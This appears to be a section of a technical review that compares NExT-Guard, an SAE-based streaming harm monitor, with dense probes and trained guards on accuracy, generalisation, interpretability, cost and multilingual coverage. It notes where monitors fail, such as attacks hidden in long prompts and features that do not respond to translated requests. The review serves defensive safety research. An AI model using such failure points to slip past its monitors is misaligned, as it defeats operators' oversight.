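Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison on different tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, on questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the hidden state of the last token at layer 20. Their SAE probes resemble NExT-Guard in the first step, which keeps the 16 or 128 features whose mean activation differs most between the two classes. The researchers then fit the weights of these features by logistic regression.

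The baselines were a logistic regression, a regression on principal components, a nearest-neighbour classifier, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied directly to the hidden state.

With so many methods, one can always find an SAE that wins on some test set by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score and only then looks at the test data. They compared the practitioner's results with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks when they were available, and the average test score was slightly lower than without them.

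The researchers had expected SAEs to help most where data is poor, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to overfit. They cut the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results at any setting. They also compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression after randomly flipping up to half of the training labels, and the SAE probe again had no advantage.

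One of their follow-up tests bears directly on NExT-Guard, which takes each feature's maximum over a text. Earlier work at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes built this way did slightly better than their baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same pooling on 60 datasets:

| Comparison | Share of datasets on which the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|
| Last-token SAE probe against last-token baselines | 2.2% |
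| SAE probe with maxima over all tokens against last-token baselines | 19.6% |
| Best of both kinds of SAE probe against last-token and attention-pooled baselines | 8.7% |

The apparent gain in the second row came partly from letting only the SAE probe see the whole text. The Anthropic team had given its baseline the whole text too, but by taking the maximum of each entry of the hidden state. This works poorly because single entries seldom mean anything, so their maxima combine unrelated peaks. Kantamneni and colleagues instead let the baseline learn which tokens matter:

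$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(h_t \cdot q)}{\sum_u \exp(h_u \cdot q)}.$$

The vector $q$ sets how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines what the token contributes. Suppose three tokens have $h_t \cdot q$ values of 0, 0 and 3, and $h_t \cdot v$ values of 0.1, −0.2 and 2.0. The last token gets 91 per cent of the weight and the score is 1.81, compared with 0.63 for a plain average. A streaming monitor could also use this probe, because it can update both sums as each token arrives.

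Few of these tasks concern safety, and all of them require one label per text, so we can't predict from this study how NExT-Guard would compare with a dense probe. The study does show that an SAE can look better than it is when the dense baseline uses less of the text. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs on a smaller model. Newer designs performed slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

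### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

The closest test on a safety task comes from Google DeepMind. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on one set of sources and tested them on another to see which still worked on unfamiliar material.

The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from Alpaca. The researchers added four jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. They also embedded requests in innocent tasks, such as counting the words in the text. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used two different jailbreaks and two different innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. A probe that had only learned to spot alarming words, or the wording of one jailbreak,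 should do badly on the test prompts.

Dense linear probes were nearly perfect on both the familiar and the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. NExT-Guard uses a similar number of features, 32.

Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAE probe did worse than the dense probe because the SAE had been trained on too little chat text. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half of the gap. They then fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{h}$ instead of the original $h$, and it too did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts. This probe isn't limited to 20 features, so sparsity alone can't explain the gap. The SAE must have discarded or distorted information about harmful intent.

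Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment slightly favoured the dense probes. They had used SAE features to find and remove formatting differences between harmful and harmless training prompts, such as a bracket at the end. Without this cleaning, a dense probe might have relied on the brackets.

Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputes the conclusion that Smith and colleagues draw about SAEs. Their experiment tests the idea that a classifier does better when it depends on a few sensible concepts. Marks argues that this idea could be wrong, and sparse probes might generalise no better, even if an SAE split hidden states perfectly into human concepts. His objection defends SAEs as a research tool, but it doesn't support NExT-Guard, which depends on the same idea.

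Smith and colleagues' work still differs from NExT-Guard in important ways. They judged prompts rather than answers in progress, and they trained all their probes. Their result makes it likely that a dense probe on NExT-Guard's hidden states would be a strong competitor, but it doesn't show that the probe would outperform NExT-Guard.

### Two results in favour of SAE features

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the opposite result on safety tasks. They used three Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts, and toxicity in several languages. For each text, they summed each SAE feature's activations over all tokens and recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise. A logistic regression on these ones and zeros reached a macro F1 above 0.8 and generally scored higher than a probe on hidden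 states and a classifier based on word counts.

However, the hidden-state probe used only the last token, so this is the kind of comparison that misled researchers on the 60 datasets. Summing over tokens also gives the SAE classifier information about text length, since more features exceed the limit in a longer text. Jailbreak prompts are often much longer than ordinary requests, so length alone could distinguish many of them. An attention-pooled probe would be a fairer baseline.

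Even taken at face value, the result supports a different design from NExT-Guard's. In the toxicity experiment, Gallifant and colleagues varied the amount of training data and compared three inputs:

| Input to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| All SAE features, as ones and zeros | 0.85–0.90 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.80–0.85 |
| The 10 to 50 SAE features with the largest mean difference | 0.75–0.80 |

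The classifier did better with SAE features than with the hidden state only when it could use all tens of thousands of them. A few dozen features, chosen much as NExT-Guard chooses its own, did worse than the hidden state. But when the researchers averaged over different pairs of training and test languages, the small sets had a higher mean F1 than the full set.

The other favourable result comes from a deployed system. In October 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire described how probes on SAE features detect personal data at the Japanese firm Rakuten. According to Mallagundla and Patel's summary, the probes were trained on synthetic data and generalised to real traffic better than other probing methods. This contradicts the DeepMind experiment, where SAE probes did worse on unfamiliar text. One possible reason is that a phone number or an address can be recognised from a few tokens,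 while harmful intent depends on the purpose of the whole request. If so, an SAE monitor might do well on explicit instructions and badly on harm that builds up slowly.

### TopicScope: the same detectors with and without an SAE

Mallagundla and Patel's own system, TopicScope, comes closest to the missing control. It labels each token of an answer as a language model writes it. They trained the same detectors once on SAE features and once on raw hidden states, but the labels are topics, such as law, finance or healthcare, rather than degrees of harm.

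They had GPT-5.6 Luna write 10,000 conversations in which an answer moves through up to four of seven topics, and held back 1,500 for testing. The detectors read the last ten layers of Gemma 3 1B or 4B. With an SAE, each layer supplied 150 of its 16,384 features. Mallagundla and Patel chose these features in several ways:

- by the largest total activation, which requires no labels
- by how much a feature's mean differs between topics relative to its spread within them
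- by a regression on all features with a penalty that removes most of them
- separately at each token, by keeping the strongest features at that moment.

Three types of detector then learned to name the topic from token-level labels. The GRU is a recurrent network, ConvNeXt a convolutional one that sees the last 379 tokens, and the Transformer can attend to everything so far. With Gemma 3 4B, they reached these macro F1 scores on the test conversations:

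| Input | GRU | ConvNeXt | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features picked without labels | 87.4 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| Features picked by topic differences | 96.4 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| Features picked by penalised regression | 96.3 | 95.5 | 94.9 |
| Strongest features at each token | 92.4 | 97.1 | 94.0 |
| Raw hidden states | 96.3 | 97.5 | 94.9 |

For the GRU, using labels to pick the features added 9 points, and using the SAE added 0.1. ConvNeXt scored best on raw hidden states, 2 points higher than on the label-picked features. The settings list a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point aren't meaningful. Mallagundla and Patel conclude that accuracy doesn't require the SAE. Results were similar on the smaller Gemma 3 1B, although on that model even the features picked without labels came within about 2 points of the hidden states.

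Tests on finished texts could miss a difference between the detectors that appears when the language model writes its own text, so Mallagundla and Patel ran the detectors on Gemma's answers to 1,000 test prompts. They used two indirect measures because these answers have no token labels. Purity is the share of tokens that the detector assigns to a topic the user asked about. Full coverage is the share of answers in which every requested topic gets at least a tenth of the tokens.

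| Detector on Gemma 3 4B | Input | Purity | Full coverage | Detector's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | features picked by topic differences | 95.3% | 82.2% | 2.1 million |
| GRU | raw hidden states | 95.3% | 85.8% | 20.7 million |
| ConvNeXt | features picked by topic differences | 90.4% | 81.0% | 3.6 million |
| ConvNeXt | raw hidden states | 95.1% | 82.6% | 9.7 million |
| Transformer | features picked by topic differences | 96.3% | 76.7% | 1.4 million |
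| Transformer | raw hidden states | 88.3% | 80.8% | 7.6 million |

Hidden states gave higher coverage than SAE features for all three detectors, but the Transformer lost 8 points of purity without the SAE. Neither measure is a true accuracy score. Coverage falls when an answer skips a requested topic, even if the detector makes no mistake, and Gemma often skips topics when a prompt includes four. The measures also don't test whether a detector detects a change of topic at the right token, which a streaming guard would most need to do.

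With features picked without labels, the GRU's purity fell from 87.4 per cent on the test conversations to 69.4 per cent on Gemma's own text. An operator who checks a monitor only on finished texts from another source could miss such a weakness.

The clearest advantage of the SAE in these results is a smaller detector. A detector that uses label-picked features receives 1,500 numbers per token, however large the language model is, while one that uses the raw hidden states of ten layers of Gemma 3 4B receives 25,600. The parameter counts in the table leave out the SAE, which adds 3.84 million parameters even if the operator loads only the encoder rows for the selected features. With those rows included, the detector that uses SAE features is still smaller than the one that uses raw hidden states, with 5.9 million parameters against 20.7 million for the GRU, 7.4 million against 9.7 million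 for ConvNeXt, and 5.2 million against 7.6 million for the Transformer.

It's also uncertain whether making the detector smaller requires an SAE. For each layer, the selected encoder rows form a matrix that turns 2,560 numbers into 150. Principal component analysis could produce a matrix of the same size, and so could training a layer together with the detector. Mallagundla and Patel didn't test hidden states compressed in either way, so compression in general may explain the smaller detector.

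They also inserted jokes into answers, removed topics and changed the order of passages. None of these changes lowered macro F1 by more than 5 points. But they ran these tests only on detectors with SAE features, so the results can't show whether an SAE makes a monitor more robust.

Topics are in some ways easier to detect than harm, because they last for whole passages and occur about equally often in this dataset. Two of the seven topics, enterprise documents and human resources, do share vocabulary, and they were usually the hardest for the detectors on Gemma 3 4B. Harm may be confined to one sentence, and harmless text may use all the same words. An SAE feature that responds only to dangerous uses of a word might therefore help more with detecting harm than SAE features do with detecting topics. TopicScope gives no reason to expect this, but it can't rule it out.

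### Training-free monitors without an SAE

An operator doesn't need an SAE to avoid gradient descent either. kNNGuard classifies a new prompt by its nearest neighbours among stored examples. It adds no features or weights, and an operator can change what it blocks by changing the examples. However, it gives only one verdict per prompt. Applying the same idea to a stream would require stored examples of harmful and harmless tokens, and whole-text labels don't identify which tokens are harmful.

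The difference of means avoids this problem because its single direction applies to any hidden state. In the online discussion of the DeepMind results that Marks joined, another commenter recommends this direction for classification and calls it "still under-explored". The commenter adds that a linear probe classifies well but often picks up accidental patterns in its training data. The difference of means also captures other differences between the safe and unsafe texts, such as subject or style, so it also needs testing on unfamiliar material.

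Both methods are also training-free, which is NExT-Guard's main selling point. Until someone compares the three on the same hidden states, this is a reason to consider all of them rather than to prefer the SAE.

### Can people read the features?

An SAE could be useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because people can inspect how much each feature contributes to the score. In the earlier example with features A and B, a token scored about 2.08, of which feature A contributed 1.94. An operator can see that feature A produced nearly all of the score and look up the texts on which it usually activates. A dense probe's score is a sum of thousands of products, each of which means little on its own.

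This explanation is arithmetically exact, but how well people understand feature A determines whether it is informative. Fang and colleagues point out that the features with the highest calibration scores tend to be the best detectors of particular harms. They interpret this as a sign that the method finds specific unsafe concepts instead of keyword triggers, but keyword triggers could produce the same result. For example, a feature that responds to the word "gun" in any context could have high precision and recall on a dataset in which most texts about guns are violent.

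Their token-by-token examples can't show what the features respond to in general either. To find out, the researchers would need to describe each of the 32 features, then check whether each description predicts when its feature activates on randomly chosen texts. Safe texts containing the same dangerous words would be the most informative.

Fang and colleagues cite *Safe-SAIL* (2025), a framework for mapping safety-related SAE features, as related work. An operator could use such a map to name the features behind an alarm, provided it covers the monitor's SAE. But a feature's name may not reveal what the feature distinguishes. Kantamneni and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe features that were useful on their datasets. One feature separated Italian places from others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989, but GPT-4o described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

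A correct description of a feature can also leave out its limits. Another of their features responds to the phrase "living room" and identified it with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC dropped to 0.64 because the feature didn't activate on the French phrase at all. An operator who read only the description would expect the feature to work in both languages, and a harm feature with the same limit would miss a translated request.

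Some features have no clear meaning but are active on a large share of tokens. Smith and colleagues also warn that these features hardly affect an average interpretability score that counts each feature once, and therefore try weighting each feature by how often it activates. The same weighting would suit a streaming monitor, since a feature that activates often has more chances to set off a false alarm.

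People can still learn a lot from SAE features, especially about flaws in the data. On a dataset that mixes human and ChatGPT text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separates the two with an AUC of 0.82 but mostly responds to full stops. This exposed a flaw in the dataset, because the ChatGPT texts end with a full stop more often than the human ones. They found the same flaw with a dense probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it scored highest. The SAE made the search more convenient, partly because public catalogues already contain descriptions and examples of features.

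NExT-Guard has only about 32 features, so an operator could review all of them and delete any that respond to punctuation, file paths or the length of an answer. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, with OpenAI's o1 model as the reviewer. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant of eight features raised AUC on altered texts by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were modest compared with what the probes had lost on those texts, because even the relevant features often failed to generalize to them. Fang and colleagues describe no such review for NExT-Guard. Their formula picks the features automatically, so what the monitor stops doesn't depend on whether anyone understands them.

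In a practical guide to SAEs published in September 2026, Goodfire recommends against using one when the target concept is known in advance, according to Mallagundla and Patel. A guard's targets are usually known, because the operator has a policy and labelled examples of what it forbids. Goodfire's advice therefore implies using a dense probe by default for detection and an SAE to investigate problems that nobody has labelled yet. An operator can combine the two by comparing the dense probe's weight vector with the SAE's feature directions. If the closest match is an irrelevant feature, such as one for full stops, the operator knows what to fix before deploying the monitor.

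## What each monitor costs to run and to change

An operator might choose NExT-Guard because it is cheap, even if a sparse autoencoder adds nothing to accuracy. Fang and colleagues promise "flexible, low-cost deployment" and contrast it with the expense of training a guard on token-level labels. Besides any labels, the operator has to pay for preparing the monitor and for computation at every token of every answer.

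| Monitor | Labels | Preparation | Work per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard on Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | whole texts | an SAE for the guard, then one pass over the calibration texts | an 8-billion-parameter guard and the SAE |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | whole texts, plus token labels made by other models | training | a guard with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters |
| Kelp | whole answers | about an hour of training on 9,000 examples | a network with 20 million parameters |
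| Dense linear probe on the writing model | whole texts | one pass over the texts and a short fit | one multiplication per entry of the hidden state |

The operator needs labels and preparation only once for each policy or model. The work per token recurs with every answer, so it makes up most of the total in a busy service, and NExT-Guard saves the least on it.

### The second language model

Leaving aside attention, a language model performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen needs about 8 billion multiplications per token. Running it doubles the computation if the model that generates the text is the same size, and adds about 11 per cent if that model has 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it occupies about 16 gigabytes of memory. Fang and colleagues ran their experiments on a single A100 graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of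 memory, but they do not report latency.

An operator could avoid about half of this work by skipping the guard's layers after layer 18, the one the monitor reads. The guard is built on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Fang and colleagues don't mention this option, which would work equally well for a dense probe on the same layer. Qwen3Guard-Stream can't skip these layers because its classification heads read the last one.

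NExT-Guard could avoid running a second model only by reading the hidden states of the model that writes the answers. The experiment with plain Qwen3-8B as backbone suggests this could work when Qwen3-8B also writes the answers, but Fang and colleagues gave it finished texts in their plain-text template. A deployed chat model computes its hidden states from a conversation that includes control tokens, often after a long system prompt. Masking the control tokens doesn't remove their influence, because later tokens attend to them. The operator would have to recalibrate the monitor on conversations in the chat format, a format Fang and colleagues avoided because control tokens can destabilise the features.

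### When 32 features are enough to compute

The SAE costs little by comparison. Take hidden states with 4,096 entries, as in Qwen3-8B, and an SAE with 65,536 features. The encoder has one weight for each pair of entry and feature, so it needs

$$4{,}096 \times 65{,}536 \approx 268 \text{ million}$$

multiplications per token. Monitoring doesn't require the decoder. If the operator computes only the 32 selected features, the number falls to $4{,}096 \times 32 \approx 131{,}000$:

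| Computation | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|
| Guard with 8 billion parameters | about 8 billion |
| Full SAE encoder | 268 million |
| Kelp's added network | about 20 million |
| 32 selected SAE features | 131,000 |
| Dense linear probe | 4,096 |

A detector can skip computing the features it doesn't use when each feature has its own fixed threshold, because a feature's value then doesn't depend on the others. The Gemma SAEs in TopicScope have such thresholds, so its detectors need only the encoder rows of their selected features.

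In a TopK SAE, whether a feature is active depends on the values of the other features, so an operator who monitors one feature still has to compute them all. In the earlier toy SAE, the four features had the values 1, 2, −1 and 2.2 before the selection, and only the largest was kept. An operator who computed only the second feature would get 2, without knowing that the SAE sets it to zero because the fourth is larger. With a fixed threshold of 1.5, the operator could compute the second feature alone, because it would be active at 2 whatever the values of the others.

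Fang and colleagues describe a TopK SAE for the main version of NExT-Guard. A TopK SAE keeps only the largest activations across all its features, so computing only 32 rows doesn't reproduce their monitor. Features that the full SAE would have set to zero add to the risk score and cause extra alarms. An operator could apply a fixed cutoff, estimated from the values that TopK usually keeps in sample texts, but would then have a slightly different monitor to calibrate and test again.

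NExT-Guard* avoids this difficulty if its SAE uses a ReLU, as its formula indicates, because a ReLU is applied to each feature separately. But its random forest can use 10,000 features, and computing all of them takes about 41 million multiplications per token.

The full encoder adds only about 3 per cent to the computation of an 8-billion-parameter guard, so the short cut hardly matters there. It matters more when the monitor reads the hidden states of the model that is writing the output, because the encoder is then the main extra computation, at about 13 times that of Kelp's network.

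### Measured overheads

Multiplication counts are only a rough guide to speed, because a GPU also spends time moving weights through memory and starting each operation. Li, Wu and colleagues timed Kelp on Qwen3-8B, with a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an average over 100 runs:

| | Without Kelp | With Kelp | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.133 s | 0.134 s | 1.3 ms |
| 512 tokens | 11.40 s | 11.70 s | 0.60 ms |
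| 1,024 tokens | 22.68 s | 23.10 s | 0.42 ms |

The increase over 1,024 tokens is 1.9 per cent, which a user would not notice. The abstract's figure of less than 0.5 milliseconds per token holds only for the longer answers. By subtraction, the second 512 tokens add 0.23 milliseconds each. Kelp does the same work at every step, so random variation in the timings probably accounts for much of the difference from the first 512.

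The percentage overhead also depends on how fast the writing model runs. Li, Wu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a basic software library, without the accelerations that commercial services use, and it took 22 milliseconds per token. If a faster service took 5 milliseconds and Kelp still added 0.42 milliseconds, the overhead would be about 8 per cent, though better software would probably speed up Kelp too.

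For Qwen3Guard-Stream, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives relative times only. The Qwen team simulated a stream in which Qwen3Guard-Gen received the whole answer so far after every 32 new tokens. The streaming guard's running time grew almost in proportion to the length of the answer, while the generative guard's grew much faster. After $n$ chunks, the generative guard has read

$$32\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 16\,n(n+1)$$

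tokens of the answer. For 512 tokens, that makes 4,352, or 8.5 times the length of the answer. For 2,048 tokens, it is 32.5 times the length.

The generative guard is a causal model, so a well-built service can avoid repeating all this work by storing the results for earlier tokens and processing only the new chunk, the closing instructions and the verdict. The Qwen team resubmitted the entire text each time, so its comparison exaggerates the streaming version's advantage over an efficiently run generative version. The streaming version still runs a full language model of its own, and at equal size it needs about as much compute as NExT-Guard's backbone.

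Choosing a smaller guard may save more computation than changing the method. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream needs about 13 times fewer multiplications than the 8-billion-parameter version. In strict mode, the smaller model scores 0.9 F1 points lower on the three English prompt tests in the NExT-Guard comparison and 1.5 points lower on the three answer tests.

Alarms also add delay if the system tries to repair an answer instead of ending it. The Qwen team combined its 4-billion-parameter streaming guard with CARE, a system that holds back 40 tokens, deletes unsafe text and lets the writing model try again up to five times. In their test, users waited for an average of 70 additional tokens, or 101 when the model wrote out its reasoning first. The test set was made up mostly of harmful prompts, so ordinary traffic would trigger far fewer repairs.

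### A cheap monitor in front of an expensive one

An operator can also run an expensive guard on only a small part of the traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the cost of its safeguards this way. An earlier version had added 23 per cent to the cost of running the protected model. The researchers replaced it with an exchange classifier, a language model that reads the prompt and the answer together as the protected model writes the answer. This classifier cost about 50 per cent more to run than their version of the earlier system.

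They then put a smaller classifier in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. If the first classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$ and a share $r$ of exchanges reaches the second, the average cost is

$$c_1 + r\,c_2.$$

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10 per cent of the traffic. With $c_2 = 1$, the total is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, and the first stage accounts for 77 per cent of it. This system reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 relative to the exchange classifier. A factor of 3 came from a newer, more efficient large classifier, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

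The first stage now used most of the compute, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe on the writing model's hidden states. The final system used one-eighth of the compute of the cascade without probes and less than one-fortieth of that of the exchange classifier. If the earlier figure of 23 per cent applied to the same protected model, the final system's overhead would be a little under 1 per cent.

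Cunningham and colleagues train this probe, which uses no SAE, on one label per exchange rather than token-level labels. The loss gives more weight to the tokens most relevant to the harm. During training, they average the probe's scores over several consecutive tokens so that one spurious value can't make a whole exchange look harmful.

NExT-Guard's features could also serve as a first stage if they were computed from the writing model's own states, but a dense probe could do the same with less computation.

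Google DeepMind has also deployed probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* estimates that a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model prompted for the same task. The paper's cascade lets through prompts whose probe scores fall below a low threshold, flags those above a high threshold and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

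The researchers report that this cascade has a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. They also describe a version that sends 8 per cent of prompts to Flash. If all prompts were equally long, that version would cost about a twelfth as much as sending every prompt to Flash. The two figures can describe the same system only if the prompts it sends on are much shorter than average.

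A caption in the paper also claims that the chosen probe performs better than language models, but in the main table Flash has a lower weighted error (2.04 per cent) than the probe (2.64 per cent). The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. These figures are very uncertain, so it is safer to conclude that the two perform similarly, though their prices are very different.

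These tests cover prompts only, so they don't measure how well a probe stops an answer in progress. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99 per cent of attacks placed in very long prompts. Training on long prompts solved this for a more elaborate probe, but was 22 times more expensive because the hidden states no longer fitted into the processors' memory.

The less demanding remedy was to train on short prompts and change how the probe combines its token scores. Five versions that took maximum scores over tokens missed fewer than 2 per cent of the long attacks, but they flagged between 1.9 and 82 per cent of harmless long prompts. NExT-Guard also stops an answer when a single token scores high enough, so it may be similarly prone to false alarms on long text.

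### How fast can the policy change?

Fang and colleagues claim that NExT-Guard allows "instantaneous adaptation" to new threats, whereas a supervised guard needs new annotations and retraining. They report no experiment in which a policy changes.

Suppose a bank wants its assistant to stop giving investment advice. It would need texts labelled under the new rule, and would then have to run NExT-Guard's backbone over them, compute the feature scores and select new features. Running an 8-billion-parameter backbone over 4,000 texts of 300 tokens each requires about $10^{16}$ multiplications. At 50 trillion multiplications per second, a plausible rate for an A100, this takes about three minutes, and computing the feature statistics adds little time.

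A dense probe can be ready almost as soon. It uses the same pass over the same texts, and fitting 4,096 weights to the stored hidden states takes little computation. Even Kelp took only about an hour to train. These monitors differ by minutes of computing time, while writing the rule, labelling the texts and testing the result may take days or weeks.

Anthropic spends less time on labelling by training its classifiers on synthetic conversations generated from a written set of rules. The same method could generate calibration texts for NExT-Guard as easily as training texts for a probe.

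Adding a few new examples to the old calibration set may not be enough, because NExT-Guard's formula gives low scores to features for rare harms. If the new examples make up 2 per cent of the unsafe texts, even a feature that detects all of them without false alarms scores only about 0.14 and would probably miss NExT-Guard's top 32. The bank would have to select features for investment advice separately and give them their own threshold. Features for violence or crime are unlikely to respond to advice about shares, although Fang and colleagues say that the calibration set need not cover every category of harm. The SAE may also lack a suitable feature, for example if a drug became known only after the SAE was trained. A dense probe can use any direction in the hidden state, though it too depends on what the backbone represents.

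Every change also requires a new threshold, because a different set of features produces scores on a different scale. To set it, the operator needs new labelled texts, including harmless ones about the newly forbidden subject.

An SAE monitor may help most when a policy is relaxed. If a cybersecurity firm wants to permit discussion of hacking and knows which features respond to it, the firm can remove those features from the monitor without new labels. It would still have to check whether the same features were also detecting other harms.

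Some guards allow quicker but cruder changes. An operator can switch Qwen3Guard between strict and loose modes immediately, although the Qwen team acknowledges that the guard has no mechanism for adapting to regional policies. A general language model can follow a rewritten rule without retraining, but the operator then has to run that model.

Researchers could test the claim of fast adaptation by leaving one category of harm out of the calibration set and then adding 10, 100 and 1,000 examples of it. They could refit a dense probe on the same examples and compare the two monitors' recall on the new and old categories at the same false-positive rate.

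### A new writing model

The operator can replace the writing model without replacing the monitor if NExT-Guard uses the hidden states of a separate guard model. If it uses the writing model's own hidden states, the operator needs a suitable sparse autoencoder and a new calibration for each new writing model.

If there is no public SAE for the new model, the operator has to train one. Suppose the training covers 500 million tokens, and each token requires 4 billion multiplications in the lower half of the language model and another 1.6 billion to train an SAE with 65,536 features. At the rate assumed above, one A100 would need about 16 hours. A company can afford that, but it is hundreds of times the computing time of the calibration, and a dense probe doesn't need an SAE.

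Operators of trained monitors can at least reuse the labelled texts for a new model. Li, Wu and colleagues trained Kelp on answers from other models and tested it on answers from the model it was meant to protect. It did slightly worse than when trained on the protected model's own answers. For Qwen3-8B, training on answers from the larger Qwen3-14B worked almost as well, while answers from Llama 3.1 8B worked notably worse. Mixing answers from several models narrowed the gap. An operator could therefore protect a new model from its first day and refine the monitor later.

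Kelp has also been tested on more kinds of model than NExT-Guard, which Fang and colleagues tested only within the Qwen family. When trained separately for each of five text models from three developers, Kelp had a single-alarm F1 between 0.77 and 0.83 on the WildGuard prompts.

### Languages other than English

All six tests in the NExT-Guard comparison are in English, and the paper reports no results in other languages. The backbone was trained on many languages, but the 32 features chosen from English texts may not respond to the same harms in other languages. A feature can stop working in another language, as the "living room" feature did in French.

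The Qwen team and Gallifant et al. each tested SAE features for detecting toxicity in multiple languages, but they used whole texts, so their results don't show whether a streaming monitor would stop an answer at the right place.

Much more evidence exists for the trained guards. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these F1 scores in strict mode:

| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | Average of 30 less common languages |
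|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 92.6 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B-Stream | 91.1 | 80.3 | 71.7 | 61.5 |

The smallest guard nearly matches the largest in English but falls 20 points behind in the less common languages. An operator who chose it based on English tests would save computation but serve speakers of those languages less well. The differences are smaller on answers, where the 8-billion-parameter streaming guard scores 76.6 in English and between 73.0 and 76.8 in the other languages that the team lists separately.

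An operator could calibrate NExT-Guard or fit a dense probe on labelled texts in each language. Either monitor might also need a separate threshold for each language, because tokenisers split some languages into more tokens than others, and false alarms accumulate with the number of tokens.
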